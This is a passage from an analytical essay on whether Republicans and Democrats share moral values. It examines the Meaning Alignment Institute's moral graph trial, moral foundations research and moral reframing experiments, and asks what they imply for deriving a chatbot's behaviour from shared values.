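The report and the paper also give different numbers of links. The report counts 71 candidate links with enough votes to consider, 2 of which the institute dropped because participants disagreed about the direction. That would leave at most 69, but the paper has 100. The paper may use a looser rule, include links with fewer votes, or count a link once for each context it applies to. Neither publication explains the difference. The report also doesn't give the number of candidates that failed because the answers were scattered. If five participants call a change wiser, five call it irrelevant and five aren't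 sure, they haven't agreed, but the link wouldn't be among the 2 that the institute counts as contentious.

Still, 2 out of 71 is low. If participants had often disagreed about which value was wiser, the stricter rule would have eliminated many more links.

### What is known about the parties

The Meaning Alignment Institute says more about how Republicans and Democrats felt than about how they voted. Both groups endorsed their values, found the process clarifying and trusted it to create a wise version of ChatGPT, Republicans more strongly than Democrats. Democrats gained more respect for the other participants than Republicans did. The conservatives in this sample don't seem to have minded the process, even if it was a way of moving them to the left, as people sometimes suspect of such exercises.

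The institute says that Republicans and Democrats brought up slightly different values. It also searched the data for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and both judged value C to be wiser, and it found many. This shows that such agreement happens, but because each case requires only one person from each party, there could be many cases even if most Republicans rejected value C.

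The institute released its data with the report, and this search implies that the data connect votes to parties. It should therefore be possible to count each party's votes on each link, which would be more informative than anything in either publication. Neither publication includes the number of people who chose the abortion prompt, or a breakdown by party of the 89 percent who found their value's position fair.

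The missing counts matter more because of how the software assigned stories. Each participant read the three stories whose themes were closest to their own card, so someone whose card was about faith would tend to judge stories about faith. The 500 participants matched the country by party, but the handful who judged any one link may not have. "Faith-anchored personal growth" might have won mostly on the votes of religious people. They would be well placed to judge that question, but their agreement wouldn't show that the parties agree.

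### How many votes stand behind a link

If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 for each of 100 links. The true average is probably lower, because some participants never finished a card and some judgments went to candidates that didn't become links. If the judgments were spread over only the 71 candidates in the report, the average would be about 21 per candidate. Some links must have had more votes than others.

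The table below shows what 15 votes can establish. In this hypothetical example, 8 Democrats and 7 Republicans vote on whether the person in a story became wiser, and 12 of the 15 say yes. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of support in the wider population that would fit the sample. The calculation uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and treats the voters as a random sample.

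| Voters on one link | Said "wiser" | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 12 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| 8 Democrats | 7 | 88% | 53% to 98% |
| 7 Republicans | 5 | 71% | 36% to 92% |

The group as a whole probably favors the link, but support among Republicans could be anywhere from about a third to nine in ten. Even if all 7 Republicans had said yes, the range would be 65 to 100 percent. A realistic sample would also include independents, leaving fewer voters from each party and making the ranges even wider.

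Small samples can also hide a party's opposition. If 60 percent of Republicans would say no to a story and 40 percent would say yes, a random group of 7 would still have a majority for yes about 29 percent of the time. An apparent agreement between the parties on any one link could therefore easily be luck.

Luck is much less likely to explain the whole graph. If Republicans and Democrats who judged the same stories had usually voted in opposite directions, disagreement would have shown up repeatedly across 71 candidates, even with few votes on each. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that they split along party lines most of the time. But it can't show which links both parties support, and a company would need to know that before using the graph to answer the girl's question.

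### What has happened since 2023

The institute planned to follow the trial with a graph covering 100 cases instead of 3, built by participants from around the world. It estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. It then wanted to train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and find out whether people preferred it. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and expected an answer soon.

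In *Wise AI*, a funding request on the grants site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers within about six months. His final report there contains no results. He wrote only that other sources had covered the funding and that readers could follow the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 trained to give more thoughtful replies to harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. It marks which value inspired each part of a reply, so users can see what it was supposed to attend to. But the institute trained it on artificial conversations, for which a language model worked out what deserved attention in each situation. A list of the institute's projects likewise describes the larger moral graph as "synthetic." This may be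 a sensible way to build a model, but it provides no evidence about whether Republicans and Democrats share the values a language model proposes. The model's release page reports no test of whether users prefer it, and no paper accompanies it.

In July 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research program on aligning companies, markets and governments, as well as AI, with what people value. The program's main paper, by Edelman and colleagues, still uses the trial with 500 Americans as its case study. In February 2026, the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* praised the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude because it describes in detail what values such as honesty look like in practice. The post also criticized the constitution for having no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them,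 which the moral graph was meant to provide. In its posts up to that point, the institute had not announced a larger graph built by participants or a test in which people from both parties judged the replies of a model trained on one.

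## Surveys of whether liberals and conservatives hold different moral values

The moral graph trial didn't show whether Republicans and Democrats endorsed the same values, because its designers didn't publish the votes by party. Psychologists have asked many thousands of people about their morals and compared the answers by political leaning. Their best-known finding is that liberals and conservatives have different moral priorities, which would be a problem for a chatbot built on shared values. Later surveys suggest that the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers ask.

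### Five moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues, holds that people judge right and wrong mostly by quick intuition and that these intuitions are of five kinds. According to the theory, people evolved a concern for care because children need protection, and a concern for fairness because cooperation benefits people only if others do their part. Loyalty holds a group together against rivals, and authority keeps its hierarchy stable. Sanctity began with disgust at things that carry disease and now extends to chastity and sacrilege. Everyone is born ready to learn all five, but upbringing and culture affect how much each one matters to a person.

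Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, proposed that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. They first asked 1,613 visitors to a research website how relevant various considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone had been denied his or her rights. They left out topics like guns and gay rights so that people wouldn't simply give their side's answer. They also asked how morally relevant believing in astrology was, and dropped the 65 people who rated it highly because they probably weren't paying attention.

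Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and income. It appeared again when 2,212 Americans rated their agreement with statements such as one about a soldier obeying an order he disagrees with out of duty. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which most later research on the theory uses, combines these relevance and agreement questions.

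Graham and colleagues also tried methods that rely less on people's descriptions of themselves. In one, they asked 8,193 people how much money it would take for them to kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or accept a blood transfusion from a child molester. Conservatives wanted much more money than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or sanctity. But once the researchers controlled for religious attendance and other differences, conservatives were also slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The researchers suspect that conservatives are more averse to trading any moral rule for money.

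Finally, they counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are very liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches. Most of the counts fit the theory, but the Unitarians used more words about groups and loyalty than the Baptists did. Raters who read the passages in context, without knowing their source, found that the Unitarians often used these words to question group loyalty or praise individuality, so groups that share a moral vocabulary may not share values.

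### The case that the two sides begin from different concerns

In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) estimated, as a first approximation, that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives. They wrote that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns." This conclusion casts doubt on the idea that people who disagree politically can find agreement in their underlying values. In *Warning Bell*, Graham, Englander and colleagues (2012) likewise describe moral foundations theory as an explanation of why so many political disagreements are intractable, with the two sides reacting to different patterns of intuitive concern.

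If this is right, an interviewer who asks for the reasons behind people's slogans about abortion may only find a deeper disagreement. A conservative might explain that life is sacred and that a girl owes something to her parents and her church. A liberal could understand this and still think that only the girl's welfare and rights matter to the decision. If they were asked what a chatbot should consider, instead of what it should say, they would then argue about which considerations to include.

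But the 2009 data show a less stark difference. People across the political spectrum agreed that care and fairness were very relevant, and liberals on average did not dismiss the other three. Graham and colleagues wrote that the differences were "neither binary nor absolute" and that partisans at the extremes provided the most dramatic evidence. Their volunteers had chosen to visit research websites, so the size of the gap could be different among Americans generally. The researchers do, however, cite an early report of the same pattern in a nationally representative sample.

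Groups can differ on average and still have a lot in common. The psychologist Paul Hanel and his colleagues have argued that researchers should report how far groups' value scores overlap, as well as the gap between their averages. *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2019) reports that the authority foundation correlated with ideology at 0.34 in the 2009 research. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that this was the correlation in a population split evenly into liberals and conservatives, with bell-shaped scores in each group. The averages would be about 0.72 standard deviations apart, and the two curves would share about 72 percent of their area. A randomly chosen liberal would care more about authority than a randomly chosen conservative about three times in ten.

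People tend to overestimate how much liberals and conservatives differ. When Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked participants to fill out the questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, the participants exaggerated the real differences. So some of the pessimism about shared values comes from mistaken beliefs about the other side. Still, overlap in the population doesn't settle a dispute between the people who disagree, and even a small difference in the weight given to a value can change which reply someone prefers, as it did for Ann and Ben.

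### Judging wrongs instead of principles

The political scientists Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale (2024) think the questionnaire exaggerates the moral gap between liberals and conservatives. According to moral foundations theory, people make moral judgments intuitively and can't observe how they reach them. Yet the questionnaire asks people what their judgments depend on, so someone who wants to defend a political position may stress the principles that support it. The items are also vague. When asked about disrespect for authority, one person may picture a child being rude to a parent, and another a soldier defying his commander.

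Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore had people compare specific acts. They used 74 short descriptions of acts that each violated one moral foundation. A respondent might see a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work, which violates fairness, next to a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain, which violates care. The respondent then said which act was worse, or that the two were about the same. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov put six such pairs to each of 2,375 people in the United States and 1,598 in the United Kingdom, which produced more than 23,000 comparisons.

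The researchers then estimated how severe each political group considered each wrong. Their model works like chess ratings, which use the gap between two players' scores to predict how often one will beat the other. If a group often says leaving the dog in the rain is worse than other wrongs, that act gets a high score for that group. Leaving ties aside, a gap of 1 between two wrongs means about 73 percent of the group would call the higher-scoring one worse, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent would.

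The model also estimates the correlation between different groups' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the left and the right put the wrongs in the same order, with proportional gaps between them, while a correlation of 0 would mean that the left's scores would not help predict the right's. In April 2023, Blumenau and Lauderdale ran the same kind of comparison with the questionnaire's 30 abstract items and 2,321 Americans to test whether concrete cases made a difference.

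| Groups compared | Concrete wrongs | Abstract items |
|---|---|---|
| US left and right | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.68) |
| US strong liberals and strong conservatives | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.43 to 0.54) |
| UK left and right | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | Not tested |
| UK strong left and strong right | 0.63 (0.26 to 0.89) | Not tested |

Strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States largely agreed about which acts were worse, though their rankings of abstract principles were almost unrelated. Severity scores correlated at 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters, and at 0.98 between people who voted for and against leaving the European Union. The weakest result comes from the ends of the British political spectrum, but fewer than one in twenty British respondents placed themselves there.

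Some of the contrast may arise because severity scores for the concrete wrongs varied far more than scores for the abstract items. It is easier to agree that a cruel act is worse than a rude one than to agree whether fairness matters more than loyalty. If the researchers had chosen wrongs that nearly everyone considered about equally bad, the correlation between left and right would probably have been lower. Still, political opponents mostly agreed about which acts were trivial and which were terrible, though they could have disagreed.

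The foundations explained only about a third of the variation in how severe people found the wrongs. Ideology made no systematic difference to how people judged violations of fairness or sanctity. Conservatives put more weight on loyalty than liberals did, by about the same margin as in the questionnaire experiment, and somewhat more on authority. But they still judged the disloyal and disrespectful acts less severe, on average, than the unfair, cruel or degrading ones. A conservative who ranks authority among his highest values may still think it's worse to leave a dog in the rain than to insult a teacher.

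### What agreement about everyday wrongs implies for abortion

The main objection is that these wrongs had little to do with politics. The psychologists who originally wrote the descriptions deliberately left out overtly political content and particular social groups. Republicans and Democrats unsurprisingly agree about neglected dogs, but they might agree much less about a woman who ends a pregnancy or an officer who turns away a family at the border.

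Blumenau and Lauderdale reply that leaving out politics was an advantage. If they had asked about abortion and found polarized answers, they couldn't have told whether people had different moral intuitions or had learned their views from their party. Their results suggest that when people disagree about abortion, the reason may not be that one side cares about sanctity and the other doesn't. They also argue that differences in intuition this small can't be causing today's political polarization.

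This is a good answer for someone who wants to test moral foundations theory, but it is less useful to a company that has to answer the girl. She has asked about abortion after decades of political conflict over it, and users will judge the reply by whatever views that conflict gave them, so it hardly matters to the company whether the disagreement started with intuition or politics.

The survey does support the claim that liberals and conservatives agree on many of the surrounding questions. Both sides would probably consider it wrong for the chatbot to mock the girl, lie to her about the medical risks or help a boyfriend frighten her into a decision, since these are ordinary cases of cruelty and dishonesty. But none of the evidence shows that they agree on whether ending the pregnancy would itself be wrong, or how wrong it would be. The results apply better to the homework prompt, since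 few people have a partisan view about how to treat a boy who won't do his homework.

The findings also complicate the moral graph's method, which depends on people agreeing more readily about abstract questions. Blumenau and Lauderdale found more agreement about particular acts than about principles, much as Sunstein would have expected. Values cards fall between the two. "Finding people in her life who have more wisdom and experience" is more specific than "respect for authority," but it doesn't describe an act that anyone could judge. Abstract wording can exaggerate conflict, but it can also hide it when people endorse the same phrase and would apply it differently.

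### Whether people's politics shape their values

People who hope that shared values can settle political disputes usually assume that people's values come before their politics. If politics comes first, the values people give an interviewer may be partly justifications for positions they already held.

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) tested whether moral foundations shape politics or the reverse. It used surveys from two countries that asked the same people about their politics and moral foundations more than once, and compared how well each predicted the other. Penn State, where Hatemi works, reported that political ideology was two or three times better at predicting moral foundations, while morals did not predict ideology. Political attitudes were also more stable over time than moral foundations. These results count against a theory in which moral foundations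 are lasting traits that produce people's politics.

A poor questionnaire could create the same impression. If people's answers about loyalty contain a lot of noise, they will look unstable and predict politics badly, even if people's real concern with loyalty never changes. This worry is reasonable, because answers to the four loyalty statements in the 2009 research scored only 0.24 on a standard measure of consistency, for which researchers usually want at least 0.7. After critics raised measurement problems with an earlier paper, Hatemi and colleagues investigated and found no support for the idea that these problems explained that paper's results.

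Prediction still doesn't establish cause, as Hatemi himself pointed out. Something else, such as joining a church or moving to a new town, might change people's politics first and their moral answers a little later. *Ideology Justifies Morality* reports "consistent evidence" in its abstract that ideology predicts moral intuitions, but in a summary for other political scientists the researchers claim only "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor. The more cautious claim seems right. Politics probably has some influence on what people say about their values, but nobody has shown that it is the only influence.

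Even a partial effect would matter for a chatbot, because two opponents might endorse the same values card this year and then disagree about it after a party leader adopts its wording. But if value differences are partly caused by politics, they may be less deep than moral foundations theory suggests, and an interview that leaves out party politics might reveal some real agreement.

### Whose authority and whose loyalty

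A question about respect for authority doesn't specify whose authority. Conservatives may score higher because they think of police officers and generals, while liberals would score higher if the question made them think of environmental scientists. Voelkel and Brandt tested this possibility in two experiments with 958 Americans.

In their first experiment, 542 people filled out either the original questionnaire or one of three versions rewritten to refer to liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. For example, a statement that justice is the most important requirement for a society became a statement about justice for people who are liberal. The table shows how much support for each foundation changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale. A positive number means that conservatives endorsed the foundation more. An asterisk marks results that can't be distinguished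 from zero.

| Foundation | Original | About conservatives | About middle-class people | About liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.04* | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.06* |
| Sanctity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05* |

When the items referred to liberals, conservatives no longer valued authority and sanctity more than liberals did, and liberals valued loyalty more. This is strong evidence that people's answers depend on who benefits. But the results for items about middle-class people, a group that neither side claims as its own, support moral foundations theory. Conservatives still cared more about loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberals still cared more about fairness. Liberals also put slightly more weight on care in every version.

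In their second experiment, Voelkel and Brandt asked another 416 people to rate how wrong 30 concrete acts were, from 1 to 5. The acts came from the same collection that Blumenau and Lauderdale used. In one act, a student says during class that her professor is a fool, and the altered versions describe the professor as liberal or conservative. Conservatives judged unkind acts more harshly than liberals did when the descriptions mentioned conservatives, and less harshly when they mentioned liberals.

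The unaltered descriptions are a useful check on Blumenau and Lauderdale's optimistic result. With each step toward conservatism, participants rated disloyal acts 0.26 points more wrong on a five-point scale, so very conservative people rated them about a point and a half higher than very liberal people did. Conservatives also judged disrespectful and degrading acts more harshly. These participants did paid tasks online and leaned liberal, so they represent the country less well than YouGov's respondents do. Blumenau and Lauderdale's respondents compared acts instead of rating them, and people can roughly agree on an order even if one side condemns some of the acts more strongly. Concrete cases therefore reduce the moral gap but don't necessarily remove it, especially for loyalty.

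Voelkel and Brandt suggest that people care both about their moral values and about their group, and adjust what they say when the two conflict. That would make it risky to infer a chatbot's behavior from a value that doesn't mention anyone in particular. On the moral graph's January 6 prompt, two people could both want the chatbot to encourage respect for legitimate authority, but one might be thinking of the police who defended the Capitol and the other of the president the rioters supported.

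### The same concern with harm, but different victims

The psychologist Kurt Gray rejects the idea that morality has several foundations. In his theory, people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues including Gray, gives the example of an executive burning a child alive for the closest matches and a teething baby biting a champion fighter's hand for the weakest.

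In this theory, harm is something people perceive, so they can see it in acts a researcher would call harmless, such as insulting God. Gray and Kubin argue in *Victimhood* that political division arises because liberals and conservatives often identify different victims. On immigration, one side emphasizes the danger to immigrants who cross the border, while the other emphasizes the danger to people immigrants might attack.

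In a larger version of their research, published in 2026, Womick and colleagues tested this view in 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants. They asked participants to rate how vulnerable various people and things were to harm, mistreatment and victimization. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to the environment and to marginalized groups such as immigrants and transgender people. Conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful, including police officers and executives, and to the divine, including God and the Bible. Dolan (2026) reported in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that these ratings helped predict people's stances on eight contentious issues even after the researchers accounted for participants' moral foundations. On issues about the environment and marginalized groups, the ratings predicted stances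 much better than the foundations did.

The two sides also agreed more than one might expect from their arguments. Even people at the political extremes ranked the four categories in the same order of vulnerability, with immigrants and transgender people above police officers and executives, but they disagreed about how large the differences were. People on the far left regarded executives as almost impossible to victimize, while people on the far right saw vulnerability as more evenly spread. *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*, a University at Buffalo summary (Manne, 2026), goes too far in saying that conservatives see all these groups as equally vulnerable.

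One experiment suggests that people's beliefs about who is vulnerable can change their moral judgments. The researchers had 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who then wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged his refusal less harshly, while those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, told Manne that efforts to reduce political conflict may therefore work better if they address beliefs about vulnerability instead of trying to change people's values, "which aren't that different to begin with."

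That is probably the most encouraging claim about shared values in this research, but it depends on treating vulnerability as a matter of fact, as Womick and colleagues do. They describe assumptions about vulnerability as beliefs about the world that are not moral in themselves. This makes sense for some disputes. For example, evidence about what happens to immigrants after deportation could change someone's mind about how much danger they face. But the survey questions also cover vulnerability to "mistreatment," which people can't judge without some idea of how someone or something ought to be treated.

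Abortion shows the difficulty best. In preliminary studies for the 2026 paper, conservatives saw fetuses as especially vulnerable to harm. Two people could agree on all the biology of a four-week-old fetus, including whether it can feel pain, and still disagree about whether it can be wronged. Calling this a disagreement about vulnerability doesn't make it easier to resolve. Either the question is moral, and the opponents don't share the value that matters most to the dispute, or it is factual, and the moral graph has no place to record it.

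Liberals and conservatives might both vote for a values card that told the chatbot to pay attention to "whoever could be hurt by this decision". Some of those voters would expect the reply to mention the fetus, and others would be angry if it did.

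## Experiments that appeal to an opponent's values

Persuasion experiments can test whether appealing to people's values changes their positions, which surveys comparing liberal and conservative values can't show. In moral reframing, someone argues for a position by appealing to the values of the people who oppose it. For example, the usual argument for same-sex marriage is that the law should treat all citizens equally, which appeals to fairness. The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer wrote an argument for conservatives that appealed to loyalty instead, describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. In an experiment they published in 2015, conservatives who read this argument supported same-sex marriage more than those who read the usual one.

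If this works generally, political opponents could come to want the same thing from a chatbot without giving up what they care about. But later experiments have had mixed results, and even the successful ones raise doubts about whether shared values can settle disputes.

### Arguments written for the other side

Feinberg and Willer first looked at how people argue without guidance. They asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and promised to enter anyone who wrote a persuasive argument in a draw for $50. About three quarters appealed to care or fairness, the moral foundations that liberals emphasize. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives rate more highly than liberals do. A third of the liberals contradicted one of those values, for instance by saying that their readers' religion should play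 no part in the country's laws. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals to make English the official language, 70 percent appealed to values typical of conservatives and 8 percent to values typical of liberals.

The researchers then wrote their own arguments, each about a page long, and tested them in four experiments with 258 to 306 participants per experiment. The table shows how much higher support for a position was, on a scale from 1 to 5, after people read the reframed argument than after they read a comparison article. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

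| Position | Reframed argument | Comparison article | Who moved | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Obamacare | Sanctity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness: health care is a right | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Keep military spending high | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority: the military unites a great nation | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
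| Allow same-sex marriage | Loyalty: the couples are patriotic | History of skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| Make English official | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | History of neckties | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

Half a point is half the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree," which is a lot for one page of text. The articles about skiing and neckties had nothing to do with politics, so the comparison with them makes it unlikely that the reframed arguments seemed effective only because the conventional argument had annoyed people.

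But three of the four intervals come very close to zero, so the effects could be tiny. The "conservatives" were also fairly moderate. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of their average participant, and their participants leaned liberal. In the same-sex marriage experiment, this person would score about 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 means moderate. Participants also gave their opinions immediately after reading, while the argument was freshest.

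### One value on both sides of an issue

Moral reframing assumes that the two sides have different values, since otherwise an advocate wouldn't need a different argument for each. Yet whenever it succeeds, it shows that one value can support opposite positions. Feinberg and Willer used fairness to argue for universal health care and same-sex marriage, as liberals usually do, but also for high military spending and making English the official language. People who put the most weight on fairness tended to oppose making English official, and they were the ones the fairness argument persuaded.

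That is encouraging for anyone who wants opponents to listen to each other, but not for a company that wants to derive a chatbot's behavior from a shared value. Suppose liberals and conservatives all endorsed a values card about treating immigrants fairly, and a user asked whether English should be the official language. The card would fit equally well with a reply about the better jobs open to immigrants who learn English or one about the immigrants who would struggle to deal with an English-only government.

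One could respond that fairness does favor a single position once people know the facts, and the military experiment gives this some support. Liberals who read the fairness argument became more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this belief helped explain their greater support for military spending. Fairness could settle the question for them only in combination with a belief, correct or not, about what the military does.

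The other arguments are more loosely connected to their conclusions. Someone who thinks marriage is for a man and a woman could agree that many gay couples are patriotic and see no reason to change his mind. The sanctity argument for health care was that a country with many uninsured people has more infected and unclean citizens. A conservative persuaded by this argument agrees with liberals about insurance, but a fear of contagion gives him no reason to pay for treating arthritis. He and a liberal who considers health care a right would disagree again if somebody proposed covering only infectious diseases.

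The moral graph's transition stories may sometimes persuade people in the same way, since a good writer can connect a value to a position that people who hold that value usually reject.

### A candidate who talks about family and country

The strongest evidence that moral reframing works comes from two experiments on Americans. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, described an imaginary Democrat running against Donald Trump in 2020 on a plan to reduce economic inequality. The candidate justified the plan by appealing to equality and social justice in one version, and to patriotism, family and respect for tradition in another. The first experiment had 2,443 participants from a website for paid tasks, and the second had a nationally representative sample of 1,695. The researchers preregistered the second, committing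 to their predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

Compared with the appeal to equality, the appeal to family and country raised conservatives' support for the candidate by 13 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Moderates also became more supportive, and liberals' support fell by only 3 or 4 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Support across all participants rose by 5 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Replacing a moderately progressive plan with a highly progressive one changed support by 4 points in the first experiment and about 1 in the second.

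Voelkel and his coauthors also found no sign that the framing worked better with one plan than with the other. This suggests that conservatives weren't working out which policies patriotism requires. They felt that the candidate's values resembled their own, and those who felt this most also supported him most. They may simply have trusted him because he sounded like them. If so, a chatbot that answered the girl considering an abortion in the language of her church might please Christian users whether or not they would have chosen its advice. A company that measured only their satisfaction could mistake it for agreement about what the chatbot should do.

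Messages that appeal to different values can also build support for the same policy. Dolan (2026), in *The right message can shift support for universal basic income across party lines*, described an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans on giving everyone a regular payment. Messages based on social equality and on family tradition could shift attitudes toward the payment across party lines, and people's own values shaped their reactions more than their party did.

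Progressive politicians rarely talk like the imaginary Democrat. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer counted moral words in 144 presidential debates since 2000 and found that the most progressive candidates were the least likely to appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Part of the reason may be that people don't think of such arguments. Most can recognize a good one when they see it. Feinberg and Willer showed both versions of an argument to 171 liberals and 105 conservatives and asked which would work better on the other side. Sixty-four percent of the liberals and 85 percent of the conservatives chose the reframed version. But of the liberals who thought it would work better, one in five still wouldn't use it.

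Concern about integrity seems to keep people from appealing to an opponent's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use conservative values to persuade conservatives to protect the environment. Those in favor thought it would be effective, while those against worried about their integrity. This reluctance is slight evidence that liberals and conservatives don't share these values, since a liberal who cared about sanctity as much as conservatives do would have no reason to feel dishonest appealing to it.

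### Failures on climate change

Researchers have tested moral reframing most often on climate change, where its record is much worse. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) reported that messages based on loyalty, authority and sanctity narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the research with a preregistered plan. In both of its studies, environmental appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap in attitudes or intentions.

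*Green and Good* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, compared five moral frames for climate messages. It measured people's values directly instead of guessing them from their politics. People still didn't find a message more effective, or support climate policy more, when its frame matched the moral foundations they endorsed. A mismatch did make the message seem less effective.

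In the largest test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tried the ten most-cited ways of talking about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko were among its many authors, so it can't be dismissed as the work of hostile critics. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties, although some of the theories behind the messages predicted that they would work best on particular groups.

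One of the more successful messages appealed to the purity of American land, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the megastudy. Researchers usually expect appeals to purity, or sanctity, to persuade conservatives. If the message persuaded Democrats about as well as Republicans, it probably didn't work by matching a conservative value. Perhaps most people dislike seeing a beautiful place ruined. That result would count against the theory behind moral reframing, but it would support the broader claim that opponents care about many of the same things.

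The imaginary candidate's message may have worked better than the climate messages because nobody had an opinion about the candidate beforehand. Most Americans have been hearing about climate change for decades and know which side their party is on. Abortion is much more like climate change in this respect, so the candidate's 13 points probably overstate how much a reframed message could help with the girl's question.

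### Care as the top value on both sides

The failures may also have occurred because researchers were wrong about what conservatives value. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people that compared messages based on each person's actual top moral value with messages based on an assumed one. Two of the samples matched the census and were politically balanced. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion.

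Climate messages based on a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An advocate who reads that conservatives care about sanctity and writes to all of them about purity will misjudge most of them. A company that guesses users' values from their politics risks the same mistake, even if it means to be respectful.

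This is the most direct evidence so far that political opponents share a top value, and it supports the moral graph's designers over the early accounts of moral foundations theory. But the same people disagreed about climate change before they read anything, even though both sides cared most about compassion, and a message that connected compassion to the climate moved them only modestly. The finding therefore does not support the further claim that shared values determine what an AI should do. Two people who both put care first can still disagree about whether the girl or the fetus has the stronger claim to it.

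Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, also found common ground in care and fairness. They asked 375 Americans about their values and their positions on nine moral issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage, then had them read short arguments. Arguments based on care or fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those based on loyalty, authority or sanctity persuaded only conservatives. As in the basic income experiment, people's values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of what would persuade them.

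The newer study's result partly conflicts with the earlier ones. In Feinberg and Willer's experiment, the fairness argument for same-sex marriage raised conservatives' support no more than an article about skiing did. The imaginary Democrat's appeal to equality didn't win him more support from conservatives either. But conservatives had probably heard both arguments from their opponents many times. The effect may depend on which fairness argument people read, and on which issue. The newer study had only 375 participants, too few to settle this.

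If Jansson and Strimling are right, building a chatbot on shared values would create a problem for conservatives, because both they and liberals respond to care and fairness, but only conservatives respond to the other three moral foundations. Strimling calls this difference a "built-in moral tilt in the debate" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, and he and Jansson think it helps explain why moral opinion in many countries has become more liberal.

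A process that keeps only what everyone accepts could have the same tilt. Both sides might vote for a card about the girl's wellbeing, but liberals wouldn't vote for one about her duties to her parents or her church, so it would lose. A conservative could endorse every value in the finished chatbot and still object, with some justification, that it left out half of what he cares about. How much this would affect the replies depends on the case. Care can support conservative conclusions too. For example, some people oppose abortion for the sake of the unborn child.

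### Persuaded but less willing to compromise

Even when an appeal to values changes someone's position, it may not make the dispute easier to settle. A man who thinks the chatbot should tell the girl not to have an abortion might change his position and decide that it should help her find a clinic. He might instead keep his view but compromise, accepting a chatbot that names a clinic only if she asks and also tells her about adoption. Or he might reject that compromise but respect the people who want it enough to stop thinking of them as wicked. People who hope to bridge political divides often talk as if these three changes happened together.

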